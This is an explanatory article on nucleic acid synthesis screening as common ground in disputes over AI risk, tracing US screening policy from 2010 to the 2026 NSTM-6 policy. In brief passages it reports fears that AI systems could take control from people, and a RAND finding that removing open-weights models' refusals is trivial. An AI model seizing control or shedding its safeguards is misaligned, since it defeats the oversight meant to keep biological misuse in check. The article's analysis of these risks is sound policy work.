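# Biosecurity as common ground in disputes over AI risk

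## Who disagrees about AI risk, and what biological safeguards are

Biosecurity is the work of keeping dangerous pathogens and toxins away from people who would misuse them, and of limiting the damage when that fails. Governments developed most of it before the current argument over artificial intelligence (AI), when they were concerned about the anthrax letters of 2001, the remaining stocks of smallpox, and laboratory accidents. Around 2023, AI developers and outside researchers began to warn that AI models might help someone make a biological weapon.

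People who disagree about nearly everything else in AI policy have backed the same biological safeguards. They most often name nucleic acid synthesis screening (synthesis screening for short), in which a company that makes DNA or RNA to order checks each order and the customer before making or shipping anything.

### The camps

The misuse camp worries mainly about people who would use AI to do great harm. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is a prominent member. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, he fears that powerful AI will make its intelligence available to "malicious (but otherwise average) people", and that if enough of them have an easy way to kill millions, one of them will eventually use it. Transformer explained that biological attacks have been rare largely because the few people who want to commit one seldom have the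 expertise, which Amodei thinks AI could supply.

The misalignment camp sees the danger in the AI system itself, which might pursue goals its makers did not intend and even take control from people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, has argued this for two decades. He considers a terrorist using a chatbot a lesser problem than a system that nobody can switch off.

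Researchers in the AI ethics camp focus on the harm AI does now: discrimination, surveillance, the exploitation of workers, and the concentration of power in a few companies. Two of the camp's best-known members are Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. Both regard talk of machine takeover as a distraction that is convenient for those companies.

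Another group defends open-weights models, AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. This group includes the Mozilla Foundation and Yann LeCun, for years the chief AI scientist at Meta. They fear that a handful of firms will control the technology. For every alleged danger, they ask about the marginal risk, meaning how much risk an open model adds beyond what existing technology already allows.

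Two documents published in 2023 made these differences public. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published a letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, signed it. Yudkowsky didn't sign, because he thought six months was far too short, and neither did LeCun, who rejected the premise. Gebru, Bender and two co-authors replied that the signatories were focusing on imagined future harms and neglecting actual ones. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed it too, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Critics in the AI ethics camp thought the company heads'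 signatures confirmed their suspicions.

These labels describe positions, and one person can fit more than one of them. Amodei and Bengio both write about misaligned AI as well as about terrorists. When Margaret Mitchell signed the reply to the pause letter with Gebru and Bender, she had already joined Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open-weights models. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the think tank RAND, studies misuse, yet in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) she called open-weights models a central part of the field because they support open research and free their users from dependence on a supplier.

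Guerra's team also found that interests conflict over model-level safeguards, which are protections built into an AI model or its release, such as refusals, filtered training data or limits on access. They tested several open-weights models, judged them quite comparable to the leading closed ones, and reported that removing their refusals was "pretty trivial and low-cost". Someone in the misuse camp can conclude that developers should not release such models at all. A defender of open weights can hardly accept that, and will look for a remedy elsewhere.

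### How synthesis screening works

Biology offers such a place. Getting information out of a model is, as Guerra put it, one small step on a long path, because an attacker would still need materials, a working agent and a way to release it. A downstream safeguard acts later on that path, where someone would turn information into physical harm. Ishan Mehta and Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security argue that the best point for one is DNA synthesis, where a digital sequence becomes physical material. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026), they call it the key chokepoint for intercepting misuse.

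Laboratories all over the world routinely buy synthetic DNA. A researcher sends a sequence to a provider and receives the DNA some days later. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an association of the larger providers, has a common protocol for screening orders before filling them. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes this protocol in detail.

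The order includes the customer's name, institution, shipping address and contact details, and the provider checks the name against national lists of barred parties. Software then checks the order for sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. It does this by comparing the ordered sequence with a shared database of regulated pathogens and at least one large public archive of known genes. If it finds no match of concern, and nothing about the customer looks wrong, the order goes ahead.

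When an order matches, a human expert reviews it, because people who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests have good reason to order parts of dangerous organisms. The expert accepts the order, accepts it subject to further checks on the customer, or rejects it. In these further checks, the more thorough part of customer screening, the provider verifies who the buyer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the order. Since 2017, IGSC members have committed to supply DNA from regulated pathogens only to genuine government, university, non-profit and industrial laboratories with legitimate research needs. Under federal guidance, an American provider that still has doubts should contact the FBI. Providers also keep records, for eight years under the IGSC's rules, so that investigators can trace who bought what.

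Providers face two difficulties throughout this procedure, the cost of expert review and the definition of a sequence of concern. Reviewers cost as much as ever while the price of DNA keeps falling, so review takes a growing share of a thin margin. Screening against official lists of regulated organisms is clear and cheap, but a gene can be dangerous without being on a list. Judging sequences by what they do would be better but is much harder. Many providers have asked the government for an official database of dangerous sequences, though others have pointed out that a public one would itself be a hazard.

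Benchtop synthesizers need separate rules because they make DNA in the user's laboratory, so no outside supplier sees the order. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) therefore recommends that manufacturers verify their customers and that the machines identify sequences of concern before making them, according to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a summary by its preparedness office, ASPR. Resale makes customer verification harder, and when HHS asked for comments on a draft in 2022, several respondents noted that a manufacturer would have to track each machine for its whole life and that the draft did not explain how.

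### Twenty years of voluntary rules

A few companies were already screening DNA orders by 2002, long before people worried about chatbots. That year, scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook announced that they had made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Specialists were not surprised that this was possible, but policymakers took notice. Eckard Wimmer, who led the team, said he had meant the work as a warning. Many companies still did not screen orders in 2006, when a reporter for *The Guardian* ordered a short fragment of smallpox DNA for delivery to a house in London.

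The industry had its own reasons to act. In 2004, Congress passed a law that made unauthorized synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law defined the virus so broadly that its definition arguably covered the vaccine strain, and providers feared that filling an ordinary order could be a serious felony. According to Epstein and colleagues, the firms that formed the first industry consortium in 2006 wanted to reduce the danger of misuse and to prevent more laws of that kind.

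The manufacturers then disagreed about how much checking was enough. In 2009, two of the largest proposed screening orders automatically, with no human review, against a preselected list of worrying sequences that they would keep updating. This would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough. Critics objected, and the two firms withdrew the plan within months. That November, they and three other manufacturers founded the IGSC, whose protocol kept human expert review.

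A federal advisory board recommended in 2006 that the government mandate common screening standards and tie research money to the use of compliant suppliers. Officials preferred voluntary guidance, which they could revise as the science advanced and which required no new regulator. HHS issued that guidance in 2010, covering double-stranded DNA and sequences from regulated organisms. In 2015 the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research center, found that compliance was widespread. That is a better result than voluntary rules usually achieve, but a buyer with bad intentions needs only one supplier that does not screen. Mehta and Hopkins report that as late as 2024, major providers commonly screened but smaller ones did so inconsistently.

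In 2018 a Canadian team published its synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox. The work pushed both government and industry to rethink screening, and HHS finished revising its guidance in October 2023. The new guidance extends to RNA and single-stranded DNA. It lowers the minimum sequence length that providers should be able to detect from 200 units to 50, and defines sequences of concern by their contribution to disease or toxicity, whether or not the organism is on a list. It also addresses customers, resellers and makers of benchtop machines as well as providers. The guidance remained voluntary, but in the same month President Biden signed an executive order on AI that set out to tie federal research funding to screening.

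### Other safeguards

Screening is one of several defenses. Disease surveillance, such as testing wastewater or hospital samples, aims to catch an outbreak early, whatever its origin. Protective equipment such as respirators keeps essential workers well enough to work before a treatment exists. Vaccines and drugs, and the capacity to produce them quickly, limit how many people an outbreak kills.

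RAND (2026) combined such measures in a strategy of nine interventions. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, and one widens the screening of biological products and their buyers. Three more (early warning, attribution and rapid outbreak response) aim to deter attacks by making them less likely to succeed or stay anonymous. The remaining two detect misuse by monitoring how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs between companies and governments. Guerra and her co-authors expect a lone amateur to fail for lack of materials or information, whereas a state program can work around such barriers and has more to fear from getting caught. Screening therefore defends mainly against amateurs, the attackers AI would help most if the misuse camp is right.

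### How much AI helps a novice

Uplift is how much AI improves a person's ability to do a task compared with existing tools. Estimates of uplift in biology depend heavily on where researchers measure it.

AI's help with biology looks large in computer-based tests. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, built the Virology Capabilities Test from 322 questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported that leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, while recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. The non-profit METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, noted that OpenAI's model o3 had by early 2025 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties. Zhang, Knight and colleagues found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*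 that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate on a range of computer-based biology problems than novices with only the internet. But novices who took the virology test with AI scored 28%, about half of what the models scored alone.

The effect of AI assistance nearly disappears in laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest randomized trial on the question so far. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. All had internet access, and about half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Participants had eight weeks to work on five tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus. Their only training was in safety and some general use of AI. Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the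 three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

This result doesn't rule out that AI helps. Hong's team had planned for success rates of roughly 19% and 40%, but so few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds. When the researchers pooled all five tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (more than a doubling). Participants with AI also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. The models of mid-2025 probably helped beginners somewhat, but not enough to make them competent virologists.

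Those models are now old, and it matters why they failed. One explanation is tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice and cannot get from text. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. If tacit knowledge is the obstacle, better models will not remove it quickly. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the participants' transcripts for SecureBio and RAND and found that the models had frequently given wrong advice, and that models from 2026 were markedly more accurate. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience was never much of a defense. Accurate advice does not ensure that a beginner will succeed in the lab, and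 only another trial could measure how much it helps. Still, the transcripts make it unsafe to assume that the 2025 result applies to current systems.

In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all added precautions because, according to Hindustan Times, they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training make biological weapons. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in May, and OpenAI placed its ChatGPT agent in its "High" category for biology in July. Both companies described these steps as precautionary in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release, and neither claimed to have shown that its model could help a novice make such a weapon. People worried about misuse will consider this prudent, while skeptics will note that a company can cross the threshold without any demonstrated harm.

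In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents judged that if a repeat of Hong's trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. The trial did not test whether participants could obtain the materials, the one step that synthesis screening guards, because the laboratory supplied them all.

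### Agreement without shared reasons

The case for screening does not depend on whether AI provides uplift, because it already rested on the laboratory synthesis of poliovirus, reported in 2002, and of horsepox, reported in 2018. People who think AI adds nothing to the risk can support screening on those grounds, and it is more urgent for anyone who expects AI to make every graduate student dangerous.

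The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this kind of agreement in a 1995 article in the *Harvard Law Review*. People reach an "incompletely theorized agreement" when they support the same measure but disagree about the reasons for it. Sunstein was writing about courts, where judges with opposed philosophies must decide cases together, and he thought they were often wise to leave the deepest questions alone. Similarly, one person may want to protect an endangered species because they believe people owe it something, and another because it may one day yield a medicine. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI in "Bridging the gap" (2021). They argued that researchers concerned with present harms and researchers concerned with distant ones were wasting influence by quarreling, and could push for shared policies without settling their dispute. The DNA companies of 2006 had reached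 a similar agreement on their own when they adopted screening out of fear of both terrorists and Congress.

Such an agreement is easy to overrate. Reasons that nobody had to discuss while a measure was vague come back when someone drafts the details. A person who fears amateurs may be content with a list of known pathogens; one who fears new organisms that AI helped to design will want screening by function, at far greater cost. Three questions help to tell how deep an agreement goes:

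1. Do the parties agree on the threat?
2. Do they agree on the measure, including whether the law should require it?
3. Do they agree on its priority and its cost?

Signatures on a statement tend to hide disagreement about priority. AI companies and their critics can endorse DNA synthesis screening at almost no expense to themselves, because DNA providers and their customers pay for it. Agreeing on its priority would require them to give up more. A defender of open weights may offer screening as a replacement for limits on AI models, while someone mainly concerned about misuse wants both, and the two can sign the same sentence without noticing the difference.

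## The screening rule in the 2023 executive order on AI and what replaced it

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It addressed concerns held by most of the camps in the dispute over AI risk, with safety tests for powerful models, measures against discrimination by algorithms, and a consultation on open-weights models. Section 4.4 covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and its second half was a rule about buying DNA.

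Biden gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 180 days to write a framework encouraging suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to adopt "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening. OSTP had to decide how to identify dangerous sequences as the science changed, how suppliers should check orders and customers, and how they should report suspicious ones. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would work out specifications with industry, and the Department of Homeland Security would stress-test the resulting screening. Once the framework existed, every agency that funds life-science research had another 180 days to require its grant recipients to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that followed it.

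That condition gave the rule its force. A president cannot order private companies to check their customers unless a law lets him, and Congress had passed none that required DNA suppliers to screen. But he can set terms on the money his agencies hand out, and so many laboratories depend on federal grants that few suppliers would want to lose them as customers. In a set of questions and answers quoted in Science|Business' *US launches new controls to guard against AI being used to create biothreats*, White House officials wrote that the condition would create "powerful incentives" for screening and help "manage risks potentially made worse by AI". The legal scholar Ayelet Berman (2026) writes more generally in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* that governments can give sellers a reason to screen by regulating buyers, for instance through funding.

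The AI part of the reasoning came from that year's warnings. In July 2023 Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI systems might supply the steps most people are missing to make a biological weapon. Section 4.4 said that AI could substantially increase the risk of someone misusing synthetic nucleic acids. A rule about DNA orders addressed that risk without regulating any AI model, and it works the same way whether the buyer took advice from a closed model, an open-weights model or a textbook. The rule was also close to ready, because HHS finished revising its screening guidance in October 2023, the month Biden signed the order. The drafters, who reportedly had help from RAND, could therefore build on work that the industry already knew.

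### The 2024 Framework

OSTP published its Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on April 29, 2024, the first working day after the deadline, and revised it that September. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, recipients of federal life-science funding could buy synthetic nucleic acids, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from suppliers that adhered to the Framework.

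A supplier qualified by attesting that it met the framework's requirements. *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists these as screening sequences and customers, reporting suspicious orders to the FBI, keeping records, and following some basic information security rules. Self-attestation was cheap to run and quick to set up, but its weakness was that suppliers judged their own compliance and had an interest in passing.

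OSTP phased in the technical standard. From April 26, 2025, suppliers were to check orders in stretches of 200 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which publishes a compliance guide, a supplier flags a stretch as a sequence of concern if its best match comes from an organism or toxin on the federal control lists, unless an identical sequence also occurs in something unregulated. Without that exception, suppliers would flag many ordinary sequences, because dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless relatives.

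*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, by Cerles, Dingus-Simmons and Casagrande (2026) of the consultancy Deloitte, reports that the standard was due to tighten on October 13, 2026. Suppliers would then check stretches of 50 nucleotides and look for sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, whatever organism they came from. They would also watch for short orders that could be combined into something dangerous.

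The 50-nucleotide cutoff is a compromise between safety and trade. Cerles and her co-authors consulted eight specialists from universities, industry and non-profits, who agreed that everything of 50 nucleotides or more should be screened and that strands under 30 could be left alone. They could not agree on a rule for lengths in between. A cutoff of 30 would cover some PCR primers, the short strands that laboratories use up in routine tests, and would probably cause many false alarms. One company, Integrated DNA Technologies, ships about 90,000 short custom strands a day, and screening costs an estimated $15 an order.

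### Revocation, and a second order with the same aim

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Some accounts attribute the revocation to an order on biological research that he signed in May, but Senator Jon Ossoff (2026), a Georgia Democrat, distinguished the two in a letter to OSTP. The January revocation removed the instruction that had produced the Framework but left the Framework itself in place, so its first phase came due on April 26 without a presidential order requiring it.

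Nine days later, on May 5, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research". He gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the Framework. The drafters reused the 2023 wording that suppliers should adopt "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening, and federally funded researchers would again have to buy from suppliers that complied. Unlike Biden, Trump included penalties. He also asked for a plan to extend screening to research without federal funding. Cerles and colleagues cite an estimate that such research makes up a quarter of the research on human pathogens in the United States.

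Biden's drafters worried about AI-assisted terrorism, while the drafters of Trump's May order worried about scientists, above all those doing gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more contagious or more deadly. The president and several of his senior health officials blame such work at a laboratory in Wuhan for the COVID-19 pandemic. Someone who shares that view and thinks the talk of AI-assisted terrorism is overblown can still want DNA orders screened, and so can someone who believes the reverse. This is a clear case of incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same policy for different reasons, and the two sides reached it without having to negotiate.

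The survival of screening is more striking when compared with another part of Biden's order, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump's officials regarded such requirements as a burden on American companies, and this one lapsed with the order. Trump took up the DNA rule again in under four months. One explanation is that the rule places no requirements on AI companies, so an administration committed to freeing them from regulation could keep it without compromising that goal.

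The AI rationale returned in July 2025, when the White House published its AI Action Plan. Most of the plan is about building AI faster, but a short passage on biosecurity warns that AI could give malicious people new ways to make pathogens, and proposes screening in response. It recommends that every institution with federal research funding use suppliers that check both sequences and customers, that this be enforced rather than left to voluntary attestation, and that suppliers share information about suspicious buyers. *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, from the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute, cites the plan for treating screening as a critical safeguard in an age of AI. By that summer, the administration had two rationales for screening, one about laboratories in a binding order and one about AI in a strategy paper.

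It seems to have continued to hold both. In July 2026 the White House issued a separate policy on high-risk biological research, which Nextgov covered under the headline *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Yet Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, did not list AI among the three principles behind the policy, which concerned research too risky to pursue, monitoring across the whole biomedical enterprise, and accountability.

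### Fifteen months without a replacement

The 90 days ran out on August 3, 2025, eleven days after the Action Plan appeared, and OSTP had produced nothing. In June the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, an association of academic and industrial researchers, had used its comment, *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (2025), to ask for regular updates to the screening standards. In July the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had urged Congress, in *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), to write the funding requirement into law. It warned that otherwise "policy whiplash between administrations" could weaken the market incentives that lead suppliers to invest in screening.

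Something like that whiplash had already begun, because people disagreed about which rules applied. Suppliers and their advisers mostly carried on as though the Framework bound them. Eurofins Genomics, a large supplier, told customers in a notice that was online in September 2025, *US framework for nucleic acid synthesis screening compliance*, that federally funded buyers had to use compliant manufacturers and that stricter requirements would follow in October 2026. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's guide *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* still said in June 2026 that suppliers had been required to take six actions since April 26, 2025. As late as October 2, 2026, Ashwin Ram (2026) wrote for the legal news service Law360 that the standard would shift "from resemblance to function" on October 13. He added that the government had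 promised to issue guidance on applying the new standard before the deadline but had not done so.

Others doubted that anyone would enforce it. ASPR, part of HHS, had posted a notice that agencies would revise or replace the Framework and that it would update its page once a new one was available. In early 2026, Cerles and colleagues called both phases "planned" and reported uncertainty over how the government would implement and enforce them.

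On June 24, 2026, Ossoff, a Democrat, pressed the Republican White House to carry out its own May 2025 order on laboratory safety. He wrote to Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, that more than 400 days after the order, it was unclear whether a new framework existed at all. He asked for an answer by July 17, and also whether OSTP needed more authority from Congress. His reasons were about AI. He opened with a warning from AI company executives that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons may erode, then cited studies of AI systems that design toxic molecules and proteins.

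The Framework probably stayed in force on paper. Trump had revoked the order that produced it, but he then told OSTP to "revise or replace" it, which makes little sense if it had already lapsed. But the Framework relied on suppliers' attestations and on the terms that agencies put in their grants, and those agencies were waiting for new instructions. Suppliers therefore faced little risk of enforcement if they stopped complying, though careful ones continued.

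The Biden order first brought NIST into screening, and NIST's technical work also continued after its legal basis ended. In August 2025, the month in which OSTP missed its deadline, NIST and three non-profit organizations began a monthly test of screening. Participating suppliers receive 1,000 sequences and label each one "flag" or "no flag". The organizers score them on 400 of these, half of which they should flag and half of which they should pass, and send NIST the results without names.

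### The national policy of November 2026

The White House issued the replacement on November 5, 2026, fifteen months late. Its full name is the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, and its official short name is NSTM-6. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, set out its terms a week later in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

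As before, researchers who receive federal life-science funding, directly or through another grantee, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from sellers that meet certain requirements. These sellers, which the policy calls "Adherent Suppliers", must now be approved. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from a company that trains university staff in research rules, explains that HHS and the Department of Agriculture will keep a public list of them. To be listed, a supplier must send every order of 50 nucleotides or more through a screener that NIST has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders to federal authorities, and keep its records for at least eight years, the period that members of the industry consortium had already accepted.

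NIST will write the standards for screening, verify the screeners, and maintain both the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. Suppliers had long asked the government for an official reference of that kind. NIST will also red-team screeners and suppliers, probing them as an adversary might, which replaces self-attestation. The 2024 Framework asked suppliers to report suspicious orders, but verified screeners will now send flagged orders straight to bodies such as the FBI. A supplier that would rather not upset a customer will no longer control whether the government learns of an order.

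The 2024 Framework covered the sale of benchtop synthesizers, and NSTM-6 also covers their use. A machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized, though it may operate offline to a limited extent under conditions that NIST has checked.

The penalties come from the May 2025 order. Compliance now counts in federal payment decisions under the False Claims Act, which punishes people who obtain government money by deceit. A defendant who loses can owe three times the government's loss, and a private person who knows of the fraud can sue and keep a share of the recovery. A laboratory that breaks the rule can also lose its funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years. NTI points out that one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, which gives every university a reason to monitor its purchasing.

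Agencies will phase all this in over 340 days, and it will take full effect in October 2027. Under the 2024 Framework, suppliers were to start checking stretches of 50 nucleotides on October 13, 2026. By that measure, the change of government delayed screening by about a year but added independent testing and penalties, which the earlier version lacked. Whether the additions justify the delay depends largely on how many suppliers would have attested to the 2026 standard without meeting it, which nobody could know.

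### One order under three sets of rules

Suppose a laboratory wants 300 nucleotides of double-stranded DNA from a regulated virus, to use as a control in a diagnostic test. The purpose is legitimate, but a competent supplier will flag the sequence. The table shows how this DNA order would be treated under the 2010 guidance, the first phase of the 2024 Framework, and NSTM-6 once it is fully in force, both for a laboratory with a federal grant and for one with only private money.

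| Rules | Laboratory with a federal grant | Laboratory with private money only |
|---|---|---|
| HHS guidance, 2010 | May buy from anyone. HHS recommends that the supplier screen the order and the customer. | The same. |
| OSTP Framework, 2024 | Must buy from a supplier that attests to screening. The supplier flags the sequence, checks that the laboratory is genuine, and fills the order. | May buy from anyone. A supplier that attests to screening will probably treat the order in the same way; another may not look at it. |
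| NSTM-6, from October 2027 | Must buy from a supplier on the public list. A NIST-verified screener flags the sequence and reports the order; the supplier verifies the laboratory. Buying elsewhere puts the institution's funding at risk. | May buy from anyone. The White House encourages suppliers to screen such orders too, but does not require it. |

The 2010 guidance imposed no duty on either laboratory or on the supplier. That October, HHS presented it in *Federal Guidance Helps Protect against Misuse of Synthetic DNA* (2010) as a balance between the promise of synthetic DNA and its risks. The subject was then a matter for specialists, and HHS received 22 responses when it put the draft out for comment. Since then the government has twice tightened the rules for the first laboratory but barely changed them for the second.

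It is odd for a security measure to apply its strictest checks to federally funded researchers, whom their universities and funding agencies already know. Someone planning an attack is unlikely to apply for a federal grant first. The policy's defense is that a supplier with both federally funded and private customers may find it simpler to screen every order fully than to run two systems. That seems plausible for the big companies, most of which screened orders before any rule required it. It seems much less plausible for a supplier that sells only to private customers, which, as NTI observes, has little reason to bear the cost.

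### Tempered praise

Biosecurity specialists welcomed NSTM-6 with reservations. Phie Jacobs reported their views in *Science* ("To Deter Bioterrorism, U.S. Imposes New Rules on Ordering Synthetic DNA"), and Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* listed the article with the summary "tempered praise". *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of her report, gives the arguments of three scientists.

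Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, regards the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress. ("Voluntary" describes the HHS guidance better than the Framework, which was formally a condition of funding, though enforcement was so doubtful that the difference had come to matter little in practice.) He worries that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time and no assurance of the money to do it. The policy does make NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". This may be the most serious weakness of the design, because under NSTM-6 no screener can qualify until NIST has verified it, and no supplier can qualify without a verified screener. A shortage of money at NIST could therefore hold up the whole system, whereas under the Framework a supplier could attest to its own compliance whether or not the government had the staff to check.

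Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks the policy will make misuse harder and is glad that the government has started. He expects it to create a lot of work for universities' biosafety officers, and he hopes it will lead companies to screen all their customers, including those it doesn't cover. He finds some of the key wording vague and doubts that the minimum length of 50 nucleotides would stop a determined buyer. Cerles and colleagues' specialists had settled on the same number as practical, but Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026), writing for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, report that technical advances over the previous six months had already changed their strategy. They are now backing ways to screen shorter fragments and to guard against evasion with the help of AI. They still call NSTM-6 "a big step", but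 accept that screening could one day be less robust than they had hoped.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins objects more broadly that screening, though necessary, is one measure among many, and that a policy about synthetic DNA does not address other routes to a dangerous pathogen. She would put more money into vaccines, hospital preparedness and other defenses that help against any pandemic, natural or deliberate. She also notes that the benchtop rules apply to newly made machines. Many older ones are already in laboratories, and the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy them back.

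Her remaining worry is that the policy applies only in the United States. Cerles and colleagues cite an estimate that just 15% of DNA suppliers worldwide screen orders for sequences of concern. Sentinel aims for more than 80% of companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to check both orders and customers by 2030. But a national rule on buyers can also affect foreign companies, which will have to qualify if they want to sell to American grantees. Mehta and Hopkins expect requirements for access to the American market to spread screening abroad more readily than diplomacy would. Berman makes a similar argument about large economies in general, though she also thinks screening is only as strong as the least regulated country and therefore wants a binding international agreement.

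A future president can revise NSTM-6 as easily as Trump replaced the Framework, and the text itself requires a review at least every four years. In 2025, ARI proposed putting the requirement into law. NTI now asks Congress to reconcile two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into one that covers every supplier, whoever the buyer is. The preamble to NSTM-6 acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete against firms that skip the safeguards. A rule tied to federal grants reduces that disadvantage but does not remove it, so major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation for the whole market.

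## Two bipartisan commissions on biodefense and biotechnology

Before the White House issued NSTM-6, two bipartisan commissions had asked the government to strengthen DNA screening. One is a private group of former officials who study all kinds of biological threats. Congress created the other to keep the United States ahead of China in biotechnology. Their members supported screening without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

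### The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense

Joseph Lieberman, a former senator, and Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, led the older commission from its start in 2014, when it was called the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense. It has no legal powers. Private donors, some of whom also fund research on AI safety, pay for it. In September 2025 it joined the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington. According to the Atlantic Council's *About the Commission*, the commission's task is to assess American biodefense and recommend changes. The commissioners take biodefense to include natural epidemics, laboratory accidents and attacks, and they worry about threats to livestock and crops as well as people.

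*The National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2024), published by the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, listed eight commissioners: four Republicans, three Democrats, and Lieberman, a longtime Democrat who finished his Senate career as an independent. Lieberman had died three weeks earlier, and Donna Shalala, health secretary under Bill Clinton, later became co-chair with Ridge. All the commissioners had held elected office except Margaret Hamburg, a physician who had run the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Jim Greenwood had left Congress to lead BIO, the biotechnology industry's main trade association, and ran it for fifteen years. Eight experts advised the commissioners as ex officio members. Three had veterinary degrees, and none was known for work on AI. Anna Eshoo, a Democrat who represented part of Silicon Valley and co-wrote an early bill for mandatory screening, became a commissioner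 in 2025.

The commissioners reach their recommendations through public meetings and staff research. According to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Mission / Our Team*, they held four meetings in Washington in 2014 and 2015, where they heard from legislators, former officials, state and local representatives and other experts. Their first *Blueprint*, in October 2015, contained 33 recommendations. They then lobby for their proposals. The commission's *Congressional Hearing Handbook* (2024) suggests topics for congressional hearings on every recommendation in the later *Blueprint*.

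The commissioners' best-known proposal in 2015 was to put the vice president in charge of biodefense, because one federal department cannot give orders to another. Neither Barack Obama nor Donald Trump took it up. In 2021 the commissioners instead suggested a deputy national security adviser under the vice president, and in 2024 they asked Congress to write the national security adviser's responsibility for biodefense into law. By their count, 15 departments, nine independent agencies and one independent institution shared biodefense work at that time.

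The commissioners have also tracked how much of their advice the government followed. The 2015 report broke its recommendations into 87 action items, all of which they thought the government could carry out within five years. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Biodefense in Crisis* (2021) found that the government had completed three, taken some action on 56 and none on 22, and taken up the remaining six only as emergency measures against COVID-19. The commissioners were judging the government against their own recommendations, some of which may not have been worth the money, but three is still a low number for advice from senior figures in both parties.

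### How AI became a priority

The 2024 *Blueprint* has 36 recommendations and 185 action items. In the tenth recommendation, on AI and the life sciences, the commissioners ask the government to identify the risks, develop a framework for assessing them, and write a strategy for reducing them. In the eighth, on reducing biological threats, they ask it to "update and implement" a screening framework for DNA and RNA. OSTP published its Framework twelve days later.

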